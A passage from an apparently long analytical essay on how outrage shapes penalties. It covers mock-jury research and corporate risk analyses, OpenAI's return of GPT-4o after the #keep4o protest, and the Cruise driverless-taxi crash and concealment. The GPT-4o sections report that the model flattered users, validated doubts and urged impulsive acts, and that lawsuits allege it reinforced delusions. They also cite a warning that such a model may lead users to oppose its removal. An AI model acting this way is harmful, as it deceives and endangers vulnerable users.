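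Several penalties for AI companies also have no natural upper limit, including fines, bans and release delays. Two equally outraged officials could therefore disagree, one choosing a one-month suspension and the other a two-year one, and each might wrongly conclude that the other had different values.

### What changed when jurors talked

In a second study, which Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman published in 2000, over 3,000 people eligible for jury service watched a video of a case, read about it, and privately wrote down either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a sum in dollars. Unlike the simulated jurors, they then met in more than 500 six-person juries and talked until they agreed on a verdict.

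Discussion made punishment ratings more extreme in both directions. When the median juror's initial rating was four or above, the jury's final rating was usually higher than that, and when the median was below four, the final rating was lower. Sunstein contrasts a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht with a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped suddenly. Jurors saw the yacht case as serious wrongdoing and became harsher as they talked, but they saw the escalator case as more of an accident and became more lenient.

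Discussion raised dollar awards, even in cases where individuals had favoured small sums. In the yacht case, the median individual favoured $450,000 and the median jury awarded $1 million. According to Feigenson, 83% of the juries that awarded anything went above their median member's private figure, and 27% matched or exceeded their harshest member's. The researchers called this rise the severity shift.

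Sunstein gives the private figures from three juries with especially large shifts. (The lists for the second and third juries contain only five figures, so the medians and means for those are approximate.)

| Private figures before discussion ($ million) | Median | Mean | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.3, 2, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 2, 5, 10 | 2 | 3.5 | 50 |
| 2, 2, 2.5, 50, 100 | 2.5 | 31.3 | 100 |

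Before the discussion, half the members of the first jury wanted $10 million and two wanted $300,000 or less. A compromise would have been around $5 or $6 million, but they agreed on $15 million, 50% more than anyone had first wanted. The two most lenient jurors accepted at least 50 times their original figures.

Discussion also made dollar awards less predictable, though people often hope that a committee will average out its members' quirks. In the five cases that drew the largest awards, the median jury awarded $10 million, but one jury in ten awarded $510,000 or less and one in ten awarded $29 million or more.

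### Why groups move

The shift in punishment ratings is an example of group polarization, the tendency of a like-minded group to end a discussion further in the direction it already leaned. Group polarization has two standard explanations.

One explanation is that the group hears more arguments for one side. Suppose five of six jurors lean towards a heavy penalty, and each juror has thought of two arguments for their own view. The discussion could then include ten arguments for severity and two for leniency. A juror who listens fairly to all twelve will tend to become harsher, even though the imbalance mostly reflects who happened to be on the jury.

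The other is comparison. Members of small groups don't like to stray far from what everyone else seems to think. A juror who considered herself tough on careless companies may raise her figure when she finds the others are tougher.

Neither explains why dollar awards went up even in the mild cases. The researchers proposed that jurors who argue for more money have a rhetorical advantage. A juror can easily say that a big corporation won't notice $1 million, but it is awkward to argue for a smaller penalty on the corporation's behalf. Because dollar awards have no upper limit, a juror who wants more can propose almost any amount.

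Part of the shift is statistical, as the third jury in the table shows. Two very high figures pulled its mean up to about $31 million, so a jury that averaged its members' views would have gone far above the median of $2.5 million. But averaging can't explain the first two juries, whose verdicts were higher than every member's figure. Juries whose members started in rough agreement also shifted as much as juries whose members disagreed, so the shift isn't simply due to everyone giving in to one extremist.

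Feigenson offers a more flattering account. Jurors heard good arguments that hadn't occurred to them, and sensibly changed their minds, which is what deliberation is for. This probably happened in some juries. Nobody analysed what the jurors said to each other, so the study can't tell good persuasion from bad. However, if discussion mainly brought out the best arguments, juries that heard the same case should have ended up closer together, and their awards spread further apart. (Some of that extra spread, though not all of it, came from the awards being larger.)

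Sunstein concluded in 2024 that group discussion makes outraged people more outraged, but he cites the 2000 study as evidence. Jurors in that study were asked about punishment and money, but not asked to rate their outrage after discussion. His conclusion is a reasonable inference from the close link between outrage and punishment in the earlier study. However, none of these experiments measured how angry jurors felt, and a person can call a firm's conduct "absolutely outrageous" without feeling angry.

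Discussion could therefore push a committee deciding on an AI system towards leniency as well as towards a ban. A product team that sees a safety complaint as a fluke may talk itself into ignoring it, just as the juries in the escalator case became more lenient after deliberating. If members privately write down their estimates before they meet, as these jurors did, the group can at least see afterwards how far discussion moved them.

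### The outrage heuristic

Kahneman and Sunstein argued in 2005 that when people decide how much a company should pay, they answer an easier question, how outrageous the conduct was, and then convert that answer into a punishment. They called this shortcut the outrage heuristic. A good answer to the harder question of how much the company should pay might depend on the harm done, how easily the company could have got away with it, and what other companies will learn from the penalty.

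The clearest evidence for it concerns the chance of getting caught. Suppose a firm can save money by causing $200,000 of harm, and victims sue successfully only half the time. If the firm pays $200,000 whenever it loses, it pays an average of $100,000 per case and has too little reason to stop. To make it bear the full cost, a court should charge it $400,000 when it gets caught. In general, if H is the harm and q is the chance of detection, the total payment should be H divided by q, so a firm certain to be caught should pay only H.

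Sunstein and colleagues gave people the same case of wrongdoing with different chances of detection. The awards they chose did not change, even when the researchers drew their attention to the chance of detection. In a second experiment, a strong majority disapproved when a judge reduced a penalty because detection was likely and when officials raised one because detection was unlikely.

People may simply think punishment should fit the wrong. Feigenson objects that retribution is a legitimate purpose of punitive damages and that the researchers largely ignored it. I think he is right that jurors who want to give defendants the punishment they deserve aren't making a mistake when they ignore how likely the wrong was to be detected. A regulator who defends a penalty as a way to prevent future harm has less excuse for ignoring that likelihood.

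Suppose two AI developers have the same safety failure. One reports it at once, and the other hides it for a year until an employee leaks it. A penalty that ignores q, the probability of detection, would treat the underlying failures alike, and developers would learn that they might as well try to hide theirs. If concealment makes people angrier, outrage will partly correct this problem, but only in the cases that come to light.

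People also make little allowance for how unlikely an accident was when they punish companies. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi that Feigenson discusses, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected loss was $1,500 in every version. In one version, there was a one-in-ten chance of losing $15,000 of property, and in another, a one-in-a-million chance of an accident costing $1.5 billion and killing 290 people. The repair always cost more than the expected loss, yet 84% of participants voted for punitive damages, rising to at least 95% in the versions with deaths.

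About 90 judges considered the same cases. Only 30% voted to punish, but 69% did in the version with 290 deaths. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, concluded that judges were less prone than jurors to errors about risk. Feigenson replies that $2,000 and $1,500 are nearly the same, and that a person might reasonably expect an airline to spend another $500 when hundreds of lives are at stake. I find this persuasive for the cargo door, but it would be less so if the repair had cost a hundred times the expected loss.

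Outrage also depends on what people compare a case with. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) found that people judging a case alone spontaneously compare it with others of the same kind. Across many cases, this produces a pattern of penalties that the same people would reject if they saw it as a whole. An official deciding how to punish a chatbot company may likewise think only of other chatbot scandals, and not of how the government treats a carmaker or drug company that does similar damage.

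### Companies that put their risk assessments in writing

In the model of deployment, a company should estimate p and L before it releases anything. Juries have sometimes punished companies that did roughly this. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose rear-mounted fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Ford's analysts valued each burn death at just $200,000 and concluded that a fix wasn't worth the cost. Jurors then learned that the fix would have cost $11 per car, according to the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of one of Viscusi's books.

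*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether a company's cost-benefit analysis itself makes jurors angry. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker whose defective electrical system led to ten burn deaths a year. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save and decided against the repair; in others, it had made no such comparison. The company knew about the defect in every version, so jurors weren't punishing the analysis simply because it proved the company knew.

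They imposed heavier penalties on the company that had done the analysis. Feigenson reports that its median penalty was ten times higher, but the geometric mean, a kind of average that gives less weight to huge awards, was only one and a half times higher. The result (p < 0.10) also fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and I would not quote the tenfold figure without the geometric mean.

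Jurors penalized the carmaker more when it valued lives more highly. The geometric mean penalty rose by a further 20% when the company used the government's figure of $4 million per life instead of the $800,000 taken from compensation awards. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's number as an anchor because they had no reference point for the size of a penalty, and the value of a life was at least a large number with some connection to the case.

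Real juries have also imposed heavy penalties. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the cost of fires with the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. A new door part would have cost 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the death of a particular child, and forget how many vehicles would need the part and how rarely it would matter. But the plaintiffs' lawyers also accused Chrysler of calculating that it was cheaper to conceal the defect than to fix it. If that was true, jurors had good reason to be outraged, and they were reacting to the concealment as well as to a comparison of cost and safety.

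Such verdicts may have led companies to stop putting risk analyses in writing. By 2014, General Motors had recalled millions of cars because of an ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, notes that the company's 315-page report on the affair doesn't mention any safety study of the switch. Staff had instructions to avoid the word "defect". At safety meetings, managers routinely nodded in agreement to plans that everyone knew nobody would carry out, a habit that became known as the "GM nod". Viscusi attributes this culture largely to how juries had treated earlier risk analyses, and proposes legal protection for companies that do them. The timing fits his explanation, but a large company can have a bad safety culture for many other reasons.

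### What this means for AI developers

Some AI developers publish risk assessments of their own systems. If a developer writes that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to some disaster, releases it, and the disaster happens, a lawyer could present that assessment to a jury much as lawyers presented Ford's analysis.

Even a modest extra penalty for having done the analysis can remove the incentive to do it. In the earlier example with B = 10 and L = 500, releasing at once was worth 5 to the company and testing first was worth 6. Suppose that after a disaster the courts make the company pay for the whole loss, plus 50% more if they find a written analysis, in line with Viscusi's geometric mean. After a good test result, the company faces a 0.5% chance of losing 750, so release is worth 10 − 3.75 = 6.25. It gets a good result four times in five, so testing first is worth 5, the same as releasing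 at once. If the extra penalty were slightly larger, the company would do better to release without testing.

This simplified example leaves out that a company might be punished for failing to test. But it shows how outrage at a frank document can later lead people who aren't angry to make worse decisions. Such outrage would also leave companies without the written estimates they need to learn from their mistakes.

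Hindsight makes the problem worse. In another mock-jury experiment, volunteers considered a railway that wanted to carry toxic herbicides along a mountain track that regulators had declared hazardous. A third of those judging before any accident would have kept the trains off the track, while two-thirds of those told that an accident had happened voted for punitive damages. *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, by Lempert, criticizes the case for reform that the experimenters built on such results. Feigenson notes that the two groups received somewhat different information, but he still accepts that hindsight probably affects jurors because so many other studies have found that it does.

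Ford's analysis was internal, whereas a published AI risk report gives regulators and customers a chance to object before anyone gets hurt. Jurors might go easier on a company that had hidden nothing, or they might be angrier that it announced the danger and went ahead anyway. We can't tell which from the car experiments. Viscusi found in *Punitive Damages* that awards depended on how lawyers presented the company's analysis at trial, so the wording of a report may matter a good deal. A developer that explains what it did to reduce a risk will probably fare better than one that only explains why the risk was worth taking, but this is my guess, and Viscusi didn't test it.

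### How far to trust the jury studies

The oil company Exxon paid for the first study, and its successor ExxonMobil helped to fund the wider research programme. Exxon had an interest in the results because a jury had ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Sunstein and colleagues disclosed the funding and said that Exxon bore no responsibility for their conclusions. Feigenson declined to dismiss the work because of its funding. He found the experimental results mostly sound but thought the researchers often described them in a way that made juries look worse. He also noted that business groups had cited many of these studies to the Supreme Court. The funding is a good reason to read the policy proposals sceptically, but a weaker reason to doubt that the severity shift happened, since an earlier study of mock juries had found something similar.

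In 1997, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues used data on real awards to challenge the claim that awards are unpredictable. They found that the characteristics of a case predicted the logarithm of the award rather well. Sunstein and colleagues accepted this but replied that companies live "in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". On a base-10 logarithmic scale, predicting $1 million for a $10 million award is the same one-unit error as predicting $10,000 for a $100,000 award, but the first prediction is off by $9 million and the second by $90,000. The two sides can therefore both be right, and their dispute is partly about which kind of error matters.

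The problem also looks smaller in real courts than in the experiments. In the late 1980s, juries awarded punitive damages in only about 4.5% of the civil cases that reached a verdict, and judges often cut the largest awards. Most of the awards came from business disputes and deliberate wrongs, and less than 5% came from product liability cases like the ones in these experiments. Even so, Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against BMW, before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other nothing. Feigenson suggests that BMW's conduct may have been close enough to the legal line that two sensible juries could disagree about whether BMW had crossed it.

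The most basic objection is that nobody knows the correct award, so the severity shift can't show that groups punish too much. The researchers compared each jury with its own members' earlier opinions, which might have been too low. When discussion raised the yacht juries' median from $450,000 to $1 million, it might have moved them closer to the right answer.

The spread between juries' awards is stronger evidence of error, because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. If one jury awards $510,000 and another awards $29 million for the same conduct, at least one of them is badly wrong. The same would be true of an AI regulator whose panels, given the same facts, recommended a warning one week and a permanent ban the next.

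## Outrage on social media and OpenAI's return of GPT-4o

A company facing a protest on social media hears only from people who want to post, whereas researchers chose who sat on the mock juries. The company also mostly sees the posts that other people have shared. Within days of such a protest in August 2025, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, brought back GPT-4o, an older model with a known safety problem.

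### A popular model with a known fault

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

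The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". So three months before the August protest, the company had already written that users' approval can be a poor guide to whether a model is good for them.

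Withdrawing the update did not make GPT-4o safe. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before April. Wu notes that OpenAI also said GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, was better at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

### The protest and the return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others felt they had lost a companion. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

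Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on Sunday to bring GPT-4o back. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that he announced its return in a post on Tuesday. Only paying users got it back, and Altman promised them plenty of notice if it left again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

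Altman gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their work. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which he also said that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". A week later he was blunter, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

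In late September, after GPT-4o had returned, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had picked. This let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while moving some of the riskiest conversations away from it, but it also gave the protesters a new grievance.

### Retirement and lawsuits

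On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had brought the model back in August because "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (the paid plans) needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's style. The announcement doesn't mention safety as a reason for the retirement. Users had fifteen days before the retirement, less than the promised "plenty of notice". Some tried to build their own versions before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

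By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits over deaths and mental breakdowns. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued two weeks after GPT-4o came back. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

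The litigation has since grown. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to build dependency. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the private plaintiffs, says the coordinated California cases concern the design and deployment of GPT-4o in particular.

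These are allegations, and a judge who lets a case go ahead has not found that its claims are true. They also provide little evidence about whether the August return did any harm, since Raine, for example, died months before it. The cases could eventually show how dangerous the model already was when OpenAI decided to bring it back.

### Who was protesting

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from just 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

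Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest about rights. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. But 31 posts is a small sample, and people already inclined to talk about rights may have been more likely to describe the change that way.

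Wu covered eight months and 38 languages, and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, almost ten per account on average. The posts received more than 58 million views. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or roughly 110,000 for every protesting account. The account total leaves out everyone who complained on Reddit, complained without the hashtag, or was upset but said nothing.

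Anyone reading such a protest can easily overestimate how common the complaint is. Suppose that a company changes a product with a million users. The change badly upsets 1% of them and suits the other 99% well enough. If 5% of the upset users post about it, they write 500 posts. If only one in 2,000 of the contented users bothers to post, they write 495. Half of the posts are then furious, although 99 users in 100 are fine. (These figures are invented, but a large gap between how often angry and contented people post is quite plausible.)

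### Why posts look angrier than their authors

Readers can also overestimate how angry each person is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users, soon after they had posted about politics, how outraged they had felt. Other people who read the posts consistently saw more outrage than the writers had reported, and the gap was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

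In further experiments, people who overestimated the outrage of individuals also overestimated the outrage of the whole group, and they came to believe that the group was more extreme, more hostile to its opponents and more accepting of hostile language. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who read a few dozen #keep4o posts could have overestimated how angry the company's customers were.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the first three of the original paper's five studies. Duplicates inflate the sample size, which can make a weak result look strong. Carriere removed them and still reproduced all the reported effects. This is reassuring about the calculations, but the reanalysis used the same data, so it doesn't show whether a new group of readers would also overestimate outrage.

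Authors' own ratings of their outrage may also be inaccurate, because someone who has just written a furious post may not want to admit to a researcher how furious they were. If so, the readers' error was smaller than it looks. Probably no study could fully rule this out, since nobody has a direct measure of outrage.

Posts may look so angry partly because other users reward anger. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 participants supported the idea that approval caused this. People also picked up the habits of their networks. In extreme networks, where outrage was already normal, they paid less attention to how many likes they got. OpenAI's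 April update had gone wrong in a similar way, because users' thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model to flatter them.

Sharing then affects which posts a company sees. "Moral contagion" is the finding that political messages spread further when they contain words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original 2017 study with 849,266 messages and a preregistered plan. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing, compared with 20% in the original. The paper also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million observations, and found an average increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%).

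The effect of each word is small, but it compounds. At 12% per word, a message with five such words would get about 76% more shares than an otherwise similar message with none (1.12^5 ≈ 1.76). A calm complaint about a broken workflow is therefore likely to be shared less than an accusation of cruelty, even if the complaint would be more useful to the company. However, the link is a correlation, and infuriating events may produce both more moral language and more sharing.

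None of this research was about AI products, and the #keep4o posts expressed grief as well as anger. Political arguments also have two hostile sides, whereas most GPT-4o protesters wanted the same thing from a single company. It is reasonable to worry that their anger was overestimated, but this has not been established.

### What an angry feed does to its readers

Employees who follow a backlash on social media may get angrier. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, they recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they scrolled.

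A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, everyone's feed stayed the same. For the next seven, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds and others had extra ones added, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants answered short surveys in their feeds about how they felt at that moment. The table shows the differences from the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

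| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger while reading | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth towards the other party while reading | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |

Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, the hostile posts must have caused these changes. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in warmth were only two or three points out of 100, though by the researchers' comparison that is about as large as three years of growing hostility between American parties.

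The anger doesn't seem to have lasted. In a survey after the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in emotion, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. But that survey used a cruder measure and could have missed a small difference. People rated on a five-point scale how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week.

If the anger fades quickly, an executive could avoid much of it by closing the app for a while before making a decision. The colder feelings towards opponents lasted at least until the day after the experiment, so a short break would not remove them. An executive who has spent a week reading attacks on the company might therefore feel calm and still be less fair to its critics. This extrapolates from party politics to business, and five points of anger would rarely reverse a decision on their own.

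### What opinion polls add

Representative surveys avoid many of these problems, because the pollster decides whom to ask. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

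Other polls from the same year found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too quickly" in every poll that reported them separately, but the size of the Republican majority is uncertain. It was 54% in the AP-NORC poll and 66% in YouGov's early-summer poll (2026). Opinion may have shifted between the polls, or the pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

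Unease about AI is therefore common, not an illusion created by a few furious people on social media. An AI company that cited the research on overperceived outrage to dismiss its critics as a noisy fringe would be wrong, at least about the speed of development. However, the polls don't show that two-thirds of Americans are angry, because a person can believe AI is moving too fast and hardly ever think about it. A poll with a few fixed answers barely measures how strongly people feel, which social media tends to exaggerate.

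The views expressed in an online protest can also differ from general opinion. The #keep4o users were demanding more access to an AI model when other Americans were mostly worried about AI, and OpenAI's staff could not have learned about that wider worry by reading the hashtag.

Polls, however, can miss rare problems. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were devoted to GPT-4o, a random survey of 2,000 users would include about two of them. A pollster would probably not notice, even if losing the model had devastated both. A protest brings such people to the company's attention quickly and for free. One in ten American adults has used a chatbot for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so the group at risk of this kind of attachment may be larger than 0.1%.

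### A loud minority or a real mistake?

The argument that OpenAI gave in to a loud minority relies mainly on how few users were involved. A few hundred accounts produced the English-language posts in the first nine days, and OpenAI later attributed GPT-4o's return to a subset of its paying users. Altman still thought GPT-5 was better in most ways. The company had also admitted in May that it had put too much weight on what users liked, and in August it again did what vocal users wanted. It had previously reversed a decision under pressure in 2023, when its staff revolted over Altman's dismissal.

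The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI reported it almost six months after the protest, when it had already released two new models designed to win these users over. If the figure is a share of all users, it includes everyone on the free plan, who did not get GPT-4o back in August, so the share among people who could choose the model must have been higher. Even 0.1% of 700 million users is 700,000 people.

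The other reading is that OpenAI had made a real mistake and corrected it. It removed a product without warning that people had built their work around, and left them no way to keep using it. A post from one affected customer would be enough to show that this could do damage. People who preferred GPT-5 also lost nothing when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

This second reading fits later events better. According to Wu, posting under #keep4o peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, above its level the previous August. OpenAI retired the model anyway, whereas a company that simply obeyed the loudest voices would have backed down again. By then OpenAI had given notice, improved the replacements, and seen most users move to them, so the best arguments from August no longer applied. The hashtag was new in August, so the increase in posting could partly reflect a better organised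 movement.

But a mistake about notice is different from a mistake about safety. Let n be the number of people who would use GPT-4o if it returned, and b the average benefit to each of having it instead of GPT-5. Let d be the extra chance that it causes one of them a serious harm, L the size of that harm, and F the cost of keeping an old model running. Bringing it back is worthwhile if

n × (b − d × L) > F.

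Suppose b is 10 and L is 100,000. If d is one in 20,000, the expected harm per user is 5 and each user gains 5 overall. If d is one in 5,000, the expected harm is 20 and each user loses 10. In that case, having more devoted users makes the return worse, because more people are exposed to the danger.

OpenAI could learn something about n from the protest, and quite a lot about b, since people explained in detail what they valued. But it could learn almost nothing about d. People who had done well with GPT-4o had good reason to post, while anyone it had badly harmed was unlikely to ask for it back, and some of the people described in the lawsuits had died. Even with a million sincere testimonials, OpenAI could not have told whether the risk was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

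A sycophantic model also makes testimonials harder to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment part of the safety problem. This is a serious possibility, but a company could use it to dismiss any complaint. Someone who says a chatbot got them through a depression may well be right. Wu also found that among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said no other model was an equivalent substitute and 29% appealed to users' rights. People can make either complaint without being emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

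On the public evidence, OpenAI was right to reverse GPT-4o's sudden removal in response to the protest, but the protest did not show that the model was safe enough to offer for another six months. To judge that, the company needed other evidence, such as how often GPT-4o encouraged delusions compared with GPT-5, and how users in distress fared with each. If those results were bad, it could have brought GPT-4o back for a few weeks, with a fixed end date, and sent sensitive conversations to a safer model from the first day. That would still have given people time to move their work. OpenAI did start redirecting sensitive conversations, but users did not get confirmation of this until more than six weeks after the model's return.

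## Driverless cars: public outrage beside measured safety

When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, outsiders had no way to tell how often the model harmed people. Driverless cars also make some people furious, but their safety is easier to check because they have carried passengers on a large scale and their operators must report crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the California State Assembly, these companies reported 927 crashes in twelve months. Outsiders can use that count to judge safety, but only after dividing it by the distance driven and comparing the result with the crash rate of human drivers.

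### The Cruise crash and what officials heard

At about 9:30 in the evening on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors mostly owned. It braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. This is the account in the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). (The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, issues the state's permits for driverless cars.)

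Cruise briefed officials the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had played the full video several times. The California Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the state's utilities commission. The lawyers couldn't establish for certain which video the DMV had seen, but they thought Cruise had probably tried to play the full one over a bad internet connection. However, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the briefings, and those who met the DMV never mentioned it. They had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

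On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a human driver. The order applied only to Cruise, as KQED noted, so its competitor Waymo kept operating. Cruise then halted its driverless cars in every city and cut 24% of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money the service would need. The suspension badly damaged Cruise, but it wasn't the only reason the service ended.

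### Punishing concealment and judging safety

Some of the measures against Cruise concerned its cars and others concerned its honesty.

| Measure | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Unsafe behaviour after a collision, and misrepresentation |
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | Software that could pull over after hitting a person |
| State fine of $112,500, June 2024 | Withholding information for 15 days |
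| Federal criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |

The two fines would have been just as appropriate if Cruise's cars had been the safest on the road. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the state fine was the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days. The cap kept the commissioners from going higher, however angry they were, which matters given how mock juries behave when they can name any sum.

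The DMV based its safety judgment on different evidence, arguing that a car that moves off with a person underneath may be unable to respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians. It did not cite a crash rate, and Cruise's overall record couldn't have refuted its argument. The company said the crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. One injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million.

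The car's software mistook the crash for a side impact, and its standard response to a minor collision was to get out of traffic. Luu adds, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, that the car could have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the car registered as a faulty speed sensor. Any other Cruise car might have done the same. Cruise effectively conceded this when it issued a recall, with a software update that would have kept the car still. The DMV's safety argument therefore holds whether or not anyone lied.

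The timing is harder to explain, because if the cars were too dangerous to leave on the road on 24 October, they were just as dangerous on 13 October, when the DMV received the full video. On 16 October, according to a Cruise employee's message, a DMV official wanted to close out the incident before moving on to the company's expansion plans. The DMV suspended the permits eight days later, "effective immediately".

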